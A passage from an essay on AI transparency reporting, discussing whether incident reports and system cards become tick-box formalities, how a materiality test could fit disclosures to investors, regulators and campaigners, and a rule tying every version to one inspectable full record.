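Regnier, the Commission spokesman, made a similar demand of incident reports, saying they "are not just a tick-box". Whether he is right will depend on how the Commission responds to an inadequate report. The missing RubyGems report is a good early test because it is clear that a required document did not arrive, with no vague wording to interpret.

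### Written for whom?

A disclosure is also less likely to become a formality when a particular reader needs it to make a decision. Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow a rule from financial reporting, under which a fact is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to change what the report's main readers decide. Because investors decide where to put money, governments what to regulate, and campaigners which harms to pursue, one document will not serve them all. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want regular reports in a consistent format, so that readers can compare one year with the next. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted its own disclosure recommendations and is a client of Allison-Hope's.

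Their test would shorten many system cards and lengthen others. But their suggestion that benchmark results are unlikely to mean much to policymakers goes too far, since regulators need the results of tests for dangerous skills.

Naming the audience for a disclosure also shows who can act on it. A researcher can often check a score but has no power to punish anyone for a false one. The AI Office has that power over companies but little time to rerun tests, and a rejected job applicant can neither check a score nor punish a company.

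A company that writes separate documents may tell its regulator one thing and its customers another. A rule could require every version to draw on a single full record, which the company keeps and the regulator can inspect. Shorter versions could leave things out but could not contradict the full record.
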